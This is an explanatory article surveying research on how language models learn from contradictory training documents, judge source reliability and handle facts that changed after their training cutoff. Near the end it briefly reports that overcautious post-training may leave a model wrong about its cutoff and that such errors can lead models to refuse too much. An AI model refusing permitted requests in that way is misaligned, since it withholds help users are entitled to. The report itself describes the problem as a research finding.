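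The same holds for any number of competing answers. If answer i makes up a share qᵢ of the documents, the loss −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ is lowest when the model's probability pᵢ equals qᵢ for every answer, which is called frequency matching. If the bridge opened in 1934, the model that best predicts these documents gives the right year a probability of 30%.

These are shares of the text the model is trained on, counting repeats, and they can differ from shares of the web. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia's text nearly eight times as often as on Common Crawl's, so one Wikipedia article that gave 1934 would slightly outweigh seven Common Crawl pages that gave 1931.

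Real models follow this rule only loosely. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of early research, reports that whether a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact occurs in the pretraining corpus, but also on the exact wording of the prompt. Following the rule exactly would require interchangeable documents and training that continues until the loss stops falling, and many facts occur too rarely for that.

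### From probabilities to answers

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities. If it always takes the likeliest answer, it prints 1931 every time and the thirty other documents have no visible effect. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it prints 1934 about 30% of the time. Chatbots often use something in between, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the software squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which gives 1934 a chance of about 16%.

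*Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that reproducing the probabilities is not the most accurate way to answer. If, across many questions like the one about the bridge, the answer with 70% of the probability is right 70% of the time, a model that always gave that answer would also be right 70% of the time. A model that sampled its answers would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. However, a model that always gives the likeliest answer repeats the same mistake whenever the majority of documents is wrong, so asking again would not reveal the conflict.

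A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. According to *Express Your Doubts*, earlier studies generally found that training models to follow instructions makes their output probabilities less calibrated. If a chatbot answers 1931 nine times out of ten, we can therefore infer little about how many of its training documents gave that answer.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

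Suppose 50 documents give the correct year and 50 give a false one. What the model learns depends heavily on whether the false documents agree with each other.

| | All 50 false documents give the same year | The 50 false documents give ten different years, five each |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct year | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of each false year | 50% | 5% |
| Correct year against any one false year | Tie | Correct year is ten times as likely |
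| Likeliest answer | Tie | Correct year |
| Chance that a sampled answer is correct | 50% | 50% |

In every pairing in the last column, the correct year is more probable than the false one, although the model gives it no more probability than its share of the documents. This is because the false documents disagree with one another. The correct year could be the most probable even if most documents were false. With 20 correct documents and 80 false ones spread evenly over ten wrong years, the model would give the correct year 20% and each wrong year 8%.

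An error that many documents share is more damaging than the same number of unrelated mistakes. The newspapers and books that credited Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster all gave the same name, so their errors reinforced each other.

### Does training favour the correct answer?

An ideal text predictor would give each conflicting answer as often as it appears in the training data. A real model might still favour correct answers, for example because they fit better with the rest of what it has learned. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

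In one corpus the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a random error might make it 2x + 11. In another corpus the errors were coherent, meaning they followed one false rule for each type of problem. A rule that a(b + c) equals ab + c would turn the same expression into 2x + 5 and cause the same mistake in every other problem of that type.

Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his program could have generated for a problem, 12 on average for the random errors, and calculated the share of the probability that went to the correct one:

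share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the error can take. He also calculated the older measure, pair accuracy, which is how often the model rates the correct solution as more likely than one wrong solution.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share on the correct solution | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent errors: share on the correct solution |
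|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when they competed with random errors, 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. With a second corpus, built differently, the share was 59.4%. Correct solutions had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. Their share was sometimes slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to receive more probability.

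The smaller models' low shares do not mean that they favoured random errors, because small models also give some probability to solutions that never occurred in their training data. When Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus without any errors, the correct answers' share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. This effect could hide a small preference for the truth in the smallest models.

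Pair accuracy makes the model look much better because the model cannot predict which random error a problem will have. It spreads the false half of the probability over many wrong solutions, so the correct one is more probable than each of them, just as the correct year was more probable than each of ten false years. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy is 37 points above chance, about four times the advantage that remains when the probabilities of all the wrong solutions are added up.

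### The compression explanation and its withdrawal

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed the advantage of correct solutions to compression. Predicting text well and compressing it are closely related mathematically. A model can store one false rule compactly, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. On this view, a model should favour correct solutions more strongly when the competing false system takes more space to store.

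His main evidence was an experiment in which he chose one of several false rules at random for each problem in the corpus. With one false rule, the smallest model rated the correct solution as more likely in 47% of pairs. The figure was 79% with two rules and 90% with ten.

Krestnikov withdraws this evidence in the latest version. Two false rules produce two different wrong solutions to most problems, so the model splits the false half of the probability between them. The correct solution then beats a wrong one in more of the paired comparisons, even though its own probability has not risen. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of the wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

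Krestnikov also tried a single false rule that needed between 1 and 64 stored constants. Against the one wrong solution in the corpus, the correct share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rule became longer. Against all the wrong solutions that the rule could have produced, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov now says compression motivated his experiments but was not something they measured, though the title still reflects the earlier reading.

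This second experiment also produced an exception to his finding about coherent errors. The version with one constant is a single consistent false rule, yet correct solutions still won 55.6% of comparisons with it at 86 million parameters, and more in the smaller models. The rule makes only the first multiplication in a solution wrong, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the exception. So a model can sometimes filter out a coherent error, though nobody yet knows which properties of the false rule determine when this happens.

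The result did depend on whether the model could predict the error. Using models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the corpus's wrong answers were chosen from it. When the choice was random, the models gave the correct answers between 54.5% and 56.8% of the probability. When one visible digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, so that the models could learn which error to expect, that share was between 43.1% and 44.7%. Even then, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer indicated by the digit. The models may have moved towards the false system or only become less sure of the arithmetic, and the results he saved are not enough to tell which.

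The effect of frequency also depended heavily on the kind of error. With 60 coherent errors for every 40 correct solutions, the smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and with 80 for every 20 it did so in 90%. With random errors, correct solutions received more probability than their share of the training examples, even when badly outnumbered. When each problem appeared once with the correct solution and four times with different random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, while frequency matching predicts 20%.

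Krestnikov repeated the coherent test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, making the same swaps throughout the false copies, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models favoured the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter consistent falsehoods out of ordinary text either.

The 9-point advantage against random errors is harder to extend to ordinary facts. In mathematics, one rule gives the right answer to thousands of problems, and a model that learns the rule can use it to predict the correct solution. A model cannot infer the year a bridge opened from other facts about the bridge. Krestnikov tried to apply his measure to Wikipedia paragraphs with a single swapped name, but each paragraph had about 2,800 possible false names, and even a model trained on clean text gave the true name only 5.6% of the probability. It is therefore still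 unclear whether models favour isolated true facts over scattered false ones.

### Formal text as a tie-breaker

Documents that contradict each other usually differ in other ways too. One may be a newspaper report and the other a forum post full of spelling mistakes. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such differences affect which version a model learns.

They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two incompatible sets of facts about birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. For each person, five short biographies in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. They then trained Llama 2 7B further on all the biographies and compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each version. Because there were only two versions, with equal numbers of biographies, a model that ignored style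 would favour each about half the time, which avoids the problem with pair accuracy in Krestnikov's experiments.

| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
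| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The model had only a moderate preference for formal, well-spelled text, and the strength of that preference varied widely between types of fact. It chose the newspaper's version over the novel's for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers, and correct spelling did not affect which version it chose for the person's subject. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so it was not just matching the style of the statements.

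Other models showed the same tendency to different degrees. Pythia 6.9B, an open English model, favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, while two Chinese models tested on Chinese text did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. In the Pythia family the preference grew with model size.

Li and colleagues propose that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus and give those kinds more weight. They tested this by adding biographies in a neutral style. When these supported the newspapers and the novels equally often, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when they supported the novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. Invented newspaper names at the start of a text had a similar effect. This is good evidence that agreement with other documents can create or remove such a preference, but weaker evidence about where the original preference came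 from, because the researchers changed only the training after pretraining.

A preference for carefully written text can make a model more accurate where careful writers also check their facts, but it can also favor errors. A false claim written like an encyclopedia article, as the toaster hoax was, has an advantage over a correction in a casual forum post. The effect was small in these experiments, though, and a clear majority of documents on one side would probably outweigh it, as one did when the researchers reversed the preference.

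### Measuring uncertainty about disputed facts

The experiments so far use invented people or mathematics. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, looked for conflicts that models had picked up from real training data. They could not search that data, so they used the editing history of Wikipedia and Wikidata as a rough guide. Their 5,689 questions cover three kinds of fact:

- static facts, which nobody had edited in Wikidata
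- temporal facts, which editors had changed more than once, as happens when an older answer gives way to a newer one
- disputable facts, from articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, where editors had reversed each other's changes

The researchers asked each question ten times, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over different meanings. Higher entropy means less consistent answers.

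| Type of fact | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Temporal | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Disputable | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |

These figures only partly support the conclusion of Marjanović and colleagues that models have more internal conflict about facts that change or are in dispute. Llama 2 and Mistral were less consistent on disputable facts than on static ones, but Qwen2 was not. Llama 2 was slightly more consistent on temporal facts than on static ones.

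Without a document, the models answered only 9% to 13% of the static questions and 7% to 10% of the temporal ones correctly. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from guessing, since semantic entropy is high both when a model has learned competing answers and when it has learned none. The researchers found that semantic entropy tracked neither how often a fact had been edited nor how popular its subject was. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a later account from the same group, calls for new measures of intra-memory conflict.

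The difference was clearer when the researchers added a passage containing an answer. Llama 2 switched from a different answer to the one in the passage in 78% of cases for static facts, 61% for temporal facts and 64% for disputable facts. The other two models also switched most often on static facts, though Qwen2 switched almost as often on disputable ones. If this result is reliable, a good search result helps least with the questions on which the training data disagreed most.

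The number of edits was the best predictor of how far a passage shifted a model's answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27 for Llama 2). Frequently edited facts also tend to concern different subjects from facts that nobody edits, so the editing history may reflect something other than conflict. The set of disputable questions is also uncertain, because the annotators who checked them agreed only moderately.

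### Where the conflict appears inside a model

Pham and colleagues wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they wrote two biographies that differed in one fact, the person's university or employer. They continued pretraining four models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-4B, on these biographies. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same biographies, leaving out one from each contradictory pair.

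For about half of the 1,000 people (486 to 503, depending on the model), the conflicted model then completed the sentence with the fact from one particular biography of the pair. Frequency matching would suggest roughly this split when each version appears equally often, although each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A model trained on evenly conflicting data can therefore answer consistently and still be wrong about roughly half of the people.

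A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer refines the prediction. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the model's state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. In GPT-2 XL, both copies became steadily more certain through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the copy without contradictions continued towards full certainty, while the copy with contradictions became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. In the other three models, the copies also diverged only near the final layer.

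The researchers tested whether the late layers decide the answer by changing them and counting how often the model switched from one planted fact to the other. In one test, they copied the state of a late attention layer (a part of the network that gathers information from earlier words) from the copy of the model trained without contradictions into the conflicted one. In another, they amplified the 30 components, called attention heads, that contributed most to the desired answer.

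They then repeated the tests with real subjects from DynamicQA.

| Model | Copying one layer: invented people | Copying one layer: real subjects | Amplifying 30 heads: invented people | Amplifying 30 heads: real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

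Both methods worked less well on real subjects in every model. Pham and colleagues found a partial explanation. Heads that supported only one of the two competing answers were more common for invented people, whose names the models did not already know. Real names had appeared in many other contexts in pretraining, so their effects were harder to separate.

Even the conflicts about real subjects were partly artificial, because the researchers made them by replacing the answer in a real passage with a false one and training the models on both versions. A contradiction learned from thousands of pages over months of pretraining might be even harder to undo.

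The researchers also looked for a single set of attention heads that handles every conflict. The best candidates switched at most 52% of the answers for invented people and 29% for real subjects. The researchers suggest instead that separate parts of the network retrieve each version and that the stronger signal determines the answer. The evidence for this is indirect, because their search was coarse and they intervened only on attention heads. Earlier research has found that other components also help models recall facts.

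### From small experiments to large models

Although the derivation of frequency matching does not depend on model size, a large model can use more of the surrounding text to tell documents apart, so the 70% and 30% might hold for the corpus as a whole but not for the model's answer to any particular question.

The evidence on the effect of model size is limited and mixed. In one family of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with size. The advantage Krestnikov found for correct answers over random errors was no larger at 3 billion parameters than at 418 million. He makes no claims about commercial models, and his largest models had gone through less than half of their training text. Marjanović and colleagues expect the effects they found to be weaker in larger models but did not test any.

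The studies also differ in timing. In those on writing style and planted biographies, the contradictions came at the end of training, when new text can have an unusually strong effect. Krestnikov's models were trained on both versions from the start, but they learned little except mathematics.

The finding about coherent errors seems the most likely to matter in practice, because it agrees with the arithmetic of frequency matching and with the state-media experiments, where thousands of articles with the same message changed a model's answers. It also matters for data cleaning, as Krestnikov notes that filters that find errors by looking for disagreement between documents would miss coordinated errors, since the false documents support one another.

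## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

When two documents give different opening years for a bridge, a careful reader may believe the county archive over an anonymous comment. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the year each document gives, with no label showing which document is right.

A model can still learn something about reliability from agreement between documents. Suppose one website matched the rest of the corpus on 90 of 100 earlier questions, and another matched it on 60. The first site gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and the second gives 1934. If one of these dates matches the rest of the corpus, and the sites make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of 1931 are (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1. A model that ignored the sites' records would give each year a probability of 50%, while one that used them would give 1931 about 86%. Using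 the records would improve the model's predictions of the other documents on average, so training can indirectly reward relying on the first site.

But training rewards agreement between sources, so in a corpus where newspapers and books falsely credit Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster, a site that repeats the claim looks more reliable than one that names Frank Shailor.

### Invented sources with a track record

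Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from it later. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, in two stages:

1. The researchers collected facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that a question might read "What did xyz do?" and the answer "Queen".
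2. They wrote definitions linking the strings to people, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and put one of two tags in front of each. The tags were random strings too, so they had no meaning before training.
3. In the first stage, the model trained on questions, answers and definitions as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.
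4. In the second stage, it trained only on definitions, which linked new strings to new people and carried either tag.
5. The researchers then asked questions about the new strings and counted the answers that fitted the person in the definition.

The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant, and repeated the main experiment 20 times with different random strings. The model predicted both kinds of definition about equally well during training, so it had not memorised one set better. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so the difference must have come from the first stage.

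The effect was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string. But in that test, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen before did better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, though the model may have mainly learned to absorb less from the unreliable source. When they trained on both stages' data together, the reliable tag did better.

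They also varied how dependable the tags were. When the tags were unrelated to whether a definition was consistent with the answers, the model ignored them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones, even though answers in the training data contradicted the false definitions. A model that learns to trust a good source, such as an encyclopedia, may therefore also learn its mistakes more readily.

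The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. It also depended on the person's name coming last in the definition. One proposed explanation is that the first stage changes the weights so that learning a reliable definition also pushes the model towards the right answers to related questions. The researchers found some evidence for this in the weight updates but do not consider the question settled.

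A simpler experiment by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave different descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers trained the largest GPT-3 model on this text and asked it to describe the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the conflicting reports.

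| How often TechNews matched the unsourced descriptions | How often the model repeated TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model followed TechNews whenever TechNews had the better record. A model that gives one version a 75% probability and always prints its most likely answer will repeat that version every time, so the 92% in the third row doesn't mean that the model gave TechNews more weight than its record deserved. The experiment tested only whether the model could recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether it would act on the more reliable outlet's description, their early results were inconclusive.

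Both experiments included many statements that showed which source was right. On a subject where most documents are wrong, the same process would teach a model to rely on the wrong sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could have this effect.

### Signs of a source in ordinary text

In both experiments every disputed statement came with a label, but ordinary training text often has none. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that developers usually pretrain models on mixed documents without metadata such as web addresses, so models must tell sources apart mainly by style. Two documents on the same subject also rarely appear together, so models can detect a contradiction only by using what they have already learned.

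*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers who share features into "personas" and use these to tell true statements from false ones. For example, if writers who cite references usually agree with other documents, a model could treat a claim by an unfamiliar writer who cites references as probably true. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and from a synthetic experiment. The hypothesis would also fit the moderate preference for formal text that Li, Cao and colleagues found.

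An explicit label gives a clearer signal. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on a mixture of useful knowledge and "junk" to see how much of the useful knowledge they could store. In one case the junk reduced this amount by a factor of 20. With a special token in front of every useful document, the reduction was only a factor of 2, even though nobody told the model that the token marked useful text. The paper compares this to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org".

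This experiment is weaker evidence about truth than it may seem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that "useful" depended on how often documents covered a subject, not on whether they agreed with other data. The token helped the model learn claims that the training text repeated, which could include popular falsehoods.

### Adding web addresses to pretraining

Developers could restore some of the missing labels, because they usually know which website a page came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the web address before each document for most of pretraining and left it out at the end, so the model would also work without it. This let models reach the same performance with up to 33% less training. Adding a suitable address to the prompt improved results further and could reduce harmful output, so the models had evidently learned to associate addresses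 with different kinds of text.

Later results are less encouraging:

- *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained metadata sped up pretraining. Combining the address with a detailed quality score helped early on, but the final performance was close to that of a model trained without metadata.
- *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, where the researchers controlled the hidden structure of each text. Metadata made models worse at inferring that structure from short inputs, presumably because they had come to depend on the label.

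Faster learning and better benchmark scores don't show that a model will prefer the more reliable site when two sites disagree. To test this, researchers would need to put conflicting claims in the training data under real web addresses, then ask the model about them without giving the addresses. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that training with metadata might teach models about sources, but note that the existing models are small and lack modern post-training. Gracia proposes marking legal texts as corrected or uncorrected, but it is also unknown whether a model would then prefer the corrected texts when the two conflict.

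### Do models side with trusted publishers?

Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models had learned to agree with trusted publishers on disputed claims. They collected 20,871 claims that certified fact-checkers had reviewed, and kept the 14,225 with a clear verdict of true or false. Most of these were false, so a model could have scored well by rejecting everything. To prevent this, they averaged the share of true claims that the model accepted and the share of false claims that it rejected.

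| PaLM 2 model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 80% |

PaLM 2 was Google's main language model in 2023, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest. The improvement with size is notable because larger models had done worse on the early version of TruthfulQA, though the two tests use different questions.

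The wording of a question had a large effect. When the researchers asked model S to "briefly explain why" a claim was true, it explained more than 80% of the false claims as if they were true. One of these was that Munich is the capital of Germany, although the model had learned that Berlin is.

The test measures agreement with fact-checkers, which may not come from trust in them. A model could agree because it learned the verdict from the fact-check or from pages that repeat it, or because it judged the claim implausible. The prompts didn't name any source, so the results can't separate these explanations.

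### Following a source in the prompt

In the experiments with tags, a document's source affects how the weights change during training, and the model no longer has the document when someone asks a question. In their standard setup, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not recover from the model's internal state which tag a string's definition had carried, so the model probably wasn't looking up the source when it answered.

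A chatbot that uses retrieval has a different task, which is to decide how far to rely on a document in its input, often supplied with its web address. A model that learned little from anonymous forums during training may still copy a forum post when it is the only document supplied. Conversely, a model may handle labelled search results well and still have learned falsehoods from training pages whose labels were missing.

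Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test measures how models use supplied documents. The researchers invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that models could not answer from their training data. They had GPT-4o write about these inventions in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums, fan fiction and anonymous rants. Each document carried a matching web address, except the anonymous ones, whose source was "unknown". The researchers instructed models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

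The test has three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document is unreliable, and the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different numbers. In the third, the model summarizes two documents that contain different facts, and should leave out those from the unreliable one. The table shows the error rates when the unreliable document imitated 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire, and the reliable one imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica.

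| Model | Only the 4chan text | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

Most of the models chose the encyclopedia's number when the two sources conflicted, and all of them could say which sources were better when asked. But they still used the unreliable source when nothing contradicted it. OpenAI's o3 almost always answered from the 4chan text when it was the only relevant document. The same situation arises in a data void, where an unreliable page may be the only one a search engine finds.

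Models that write out their reasoning before answering generally did better, though not consistently. While preparing one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but then included a grant programme that appeared only in that story. In a test where researchers added conflicting details to real news articles, one article said Colin Powell wore a yellow shirt and another said pink. Gemini described the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still answered that it didn't know.

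These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The documents were also synthetic, and models sometimes treated the information as possibly fictional. But models tested on both synthetic documents and real news articles had higher error rates on the news articles than the synthetic average, so the use of synthetic documents probably did not cause the failures.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgment

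A model can follow a bad source because it misjudges the source's reliability, or because it judges it correctly but doesn't use that judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated these failures with a benchmark, Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different number and asked again. The site's number was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. Each of the 132 sites had a reliability score that combined several published ratings.

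The researchers measured the correlation between a site's reliability and how much a model changed its answer. A score of 0 means reliability made no difference, and 1 means models always changed their answers more for more reliable sites. All 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. Their answers depended slightly more on a site's popularity (0.07 on average) than on its reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at accepting numbers that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at taking a site's reliability into account.

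In one version of the test, the researchers asked models to rate each site before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so the models were moderately accurate about which sites were reliable. The ratings correlated at 0.46 with how far the models changed their answers, but the correlation would have been close to 1 if they had used their ratings consistently. The models therefore both misjudged sites and applied their own ratings inconsistently, so better knowledge of the sites alone would not be enough.

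The low scores may look worse than they are because the researchers paired numbers with sites at random. Reliable sites were therefore right no more often than unreliable ones, and a model that ignored the source lost no accuracy. A model might also reasonably doubt that a respected newspaper had published a number three times too high. To address this, the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution, but this made little difference.

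### When the prompt states the reliability

Models respond more clearly when the prompt contains evidence of reliability. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six gave a new forecast 15 to 41 points more credence, on a 100-point scale, when it came from the better forecaster. Five also relied more on the better forecaster about hidden natural causes, such as why a fever kept returning, but hardly more about spirits. Published ratings, by contrast, give a whole website one score, although a site can be reliable on one subject and poor on another.

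Stating a source's reliability as a number works less well. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability r and spreads its mistakes evenly among the other three, the model should multiply the odds of the option the source names by 3r / (1 − r). At 90% reliability the odds rise 27-fold, at 25% they stay the same, and at 0% the model should rule the option out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that versions of Gemma and Qwen moved substantially towards the named option at 25% and even at 0%.

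Models also differ in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested hints that were always wrong but came from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Between the lowest and highest reliability, its measure of how often models followed the hint rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma but changed little for GPT-5.4.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions can help. When they asked models to rate a source first, the correlation between its published reliability and the change in the answer rose from about 0.03 to 0.09, which is still low. Telling models to combine the old answer and the new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability also raised the correlation, but made them abandon correct answers more often. The SMeL Test prompts included instructions to judge sources and discard bad ones, but most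 models still repeated the 4chan text when they had no other source.

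## Why do models present facts that changed after training as current?

A model trained only on reliable sources would still make false claims, because some facts change after training. The training text ends at the knowledge cutoff and the weights normally stay the same after release, so more of what the model learned becomes outdated over time.

Suppose Ines Roth replaced Mark Dunne as chief executive of Norvale Pumps a month after a model's training cutoff. The training data contains pages saying that Dunne "is" the chief executive, which was correct when they were written. Asked who the chief executive is, the model also says that Dunne "is". Events after training don't change the model's weights, so the weights contain no information about his replacement. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model answering that the boxer George Foreman "is still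 alive as of 2025", though he died in March of that year.

A model could use today's date to infer some changes, such as that a president's second term must be over. But most changes don't follow a timetable, and the model may have the date wrong.

### The wrong year

Some developers put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Without it, a model can only estimate the year from its training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this estimate in two ways. They asked models for the year, and they gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" to see whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the present year implied by the model's grammar.

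In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the current year implied by verb tenses was on average about 10 months from the end of the training data. Direct questions about the current year gave worse results. Two pretrained OLMo 2 models, whose data ran to 2023, answered 2011 and 2016 on average. After the first stage of post-training, which uses example conversations, both answered 2023 every time, which was the most common year in the conversations. When the researchers added 200 to the years in the conversations and repeated the training, the model's answer also moved by 200 years. A model without a date in its prompt therefore tends to give a year close to that of its post-training data, even when people use it years later.

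Putting a date in the prompt corrects the year a model states more easily than the year its verb tenses imply. After training with a year in the system prompt, a small OLMo 2 model gave whatever year the prompt named in 94.6% of tests, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. The test was harder than ordinary use because it covered every year from 1900 to 2250. When the prompt named 2029, the tenses did shift to match. Even with the right date, a model has no information about what happened after its training.

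Models can also be wrong about their own cutoff. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of July 2024, but when Pęzik and colleagues asked it for its cutoff, it answered September 2021. They suggest that overcautious post-training may be the cause. The model may instead have repeated older chatbots' answers from its training text, since September 2021 was also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5. Such errors can lead models to refuse too much, and van Adrichem and colleagues cite two accounts of this from 2025.

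### The effective cutoff

The stated cutoff is the date of the newest text, but a corpus may contain far more old text than new. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore define an effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia. It is the date of the version of that source that a model fits best. They estimated it without access to the training data:

1. They collected about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles, in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023.
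2. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version (lower means a better fit).
3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Version the model fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020 | March 2020 |
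| OLMo 7B | early 2023 | early 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | March 2023 | mid-2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | none | January 2020 |

Cheng and colleagues then searched the open corpora for the reason. A 2023 Common Crawl release contains many copies of Wikipedia articles, in versions going back to 2016. The software developers use to remove duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly, for example in spacing or citation numbers. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data would favour the older versions, even though the newer one was there too. Falcon-RW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, so the Wikipedia text in its corpus must have come from copies on other sites.

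Pythia's effective cutoff matches its stated date because its corpus, The Pile, included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained on The Pile without duplicates has an earlier effective cutoff. This is good evidence that repetition determines which version of a text a model fits best, and suggests that developers could move the effective cutoff forward by repeating the newest copy.

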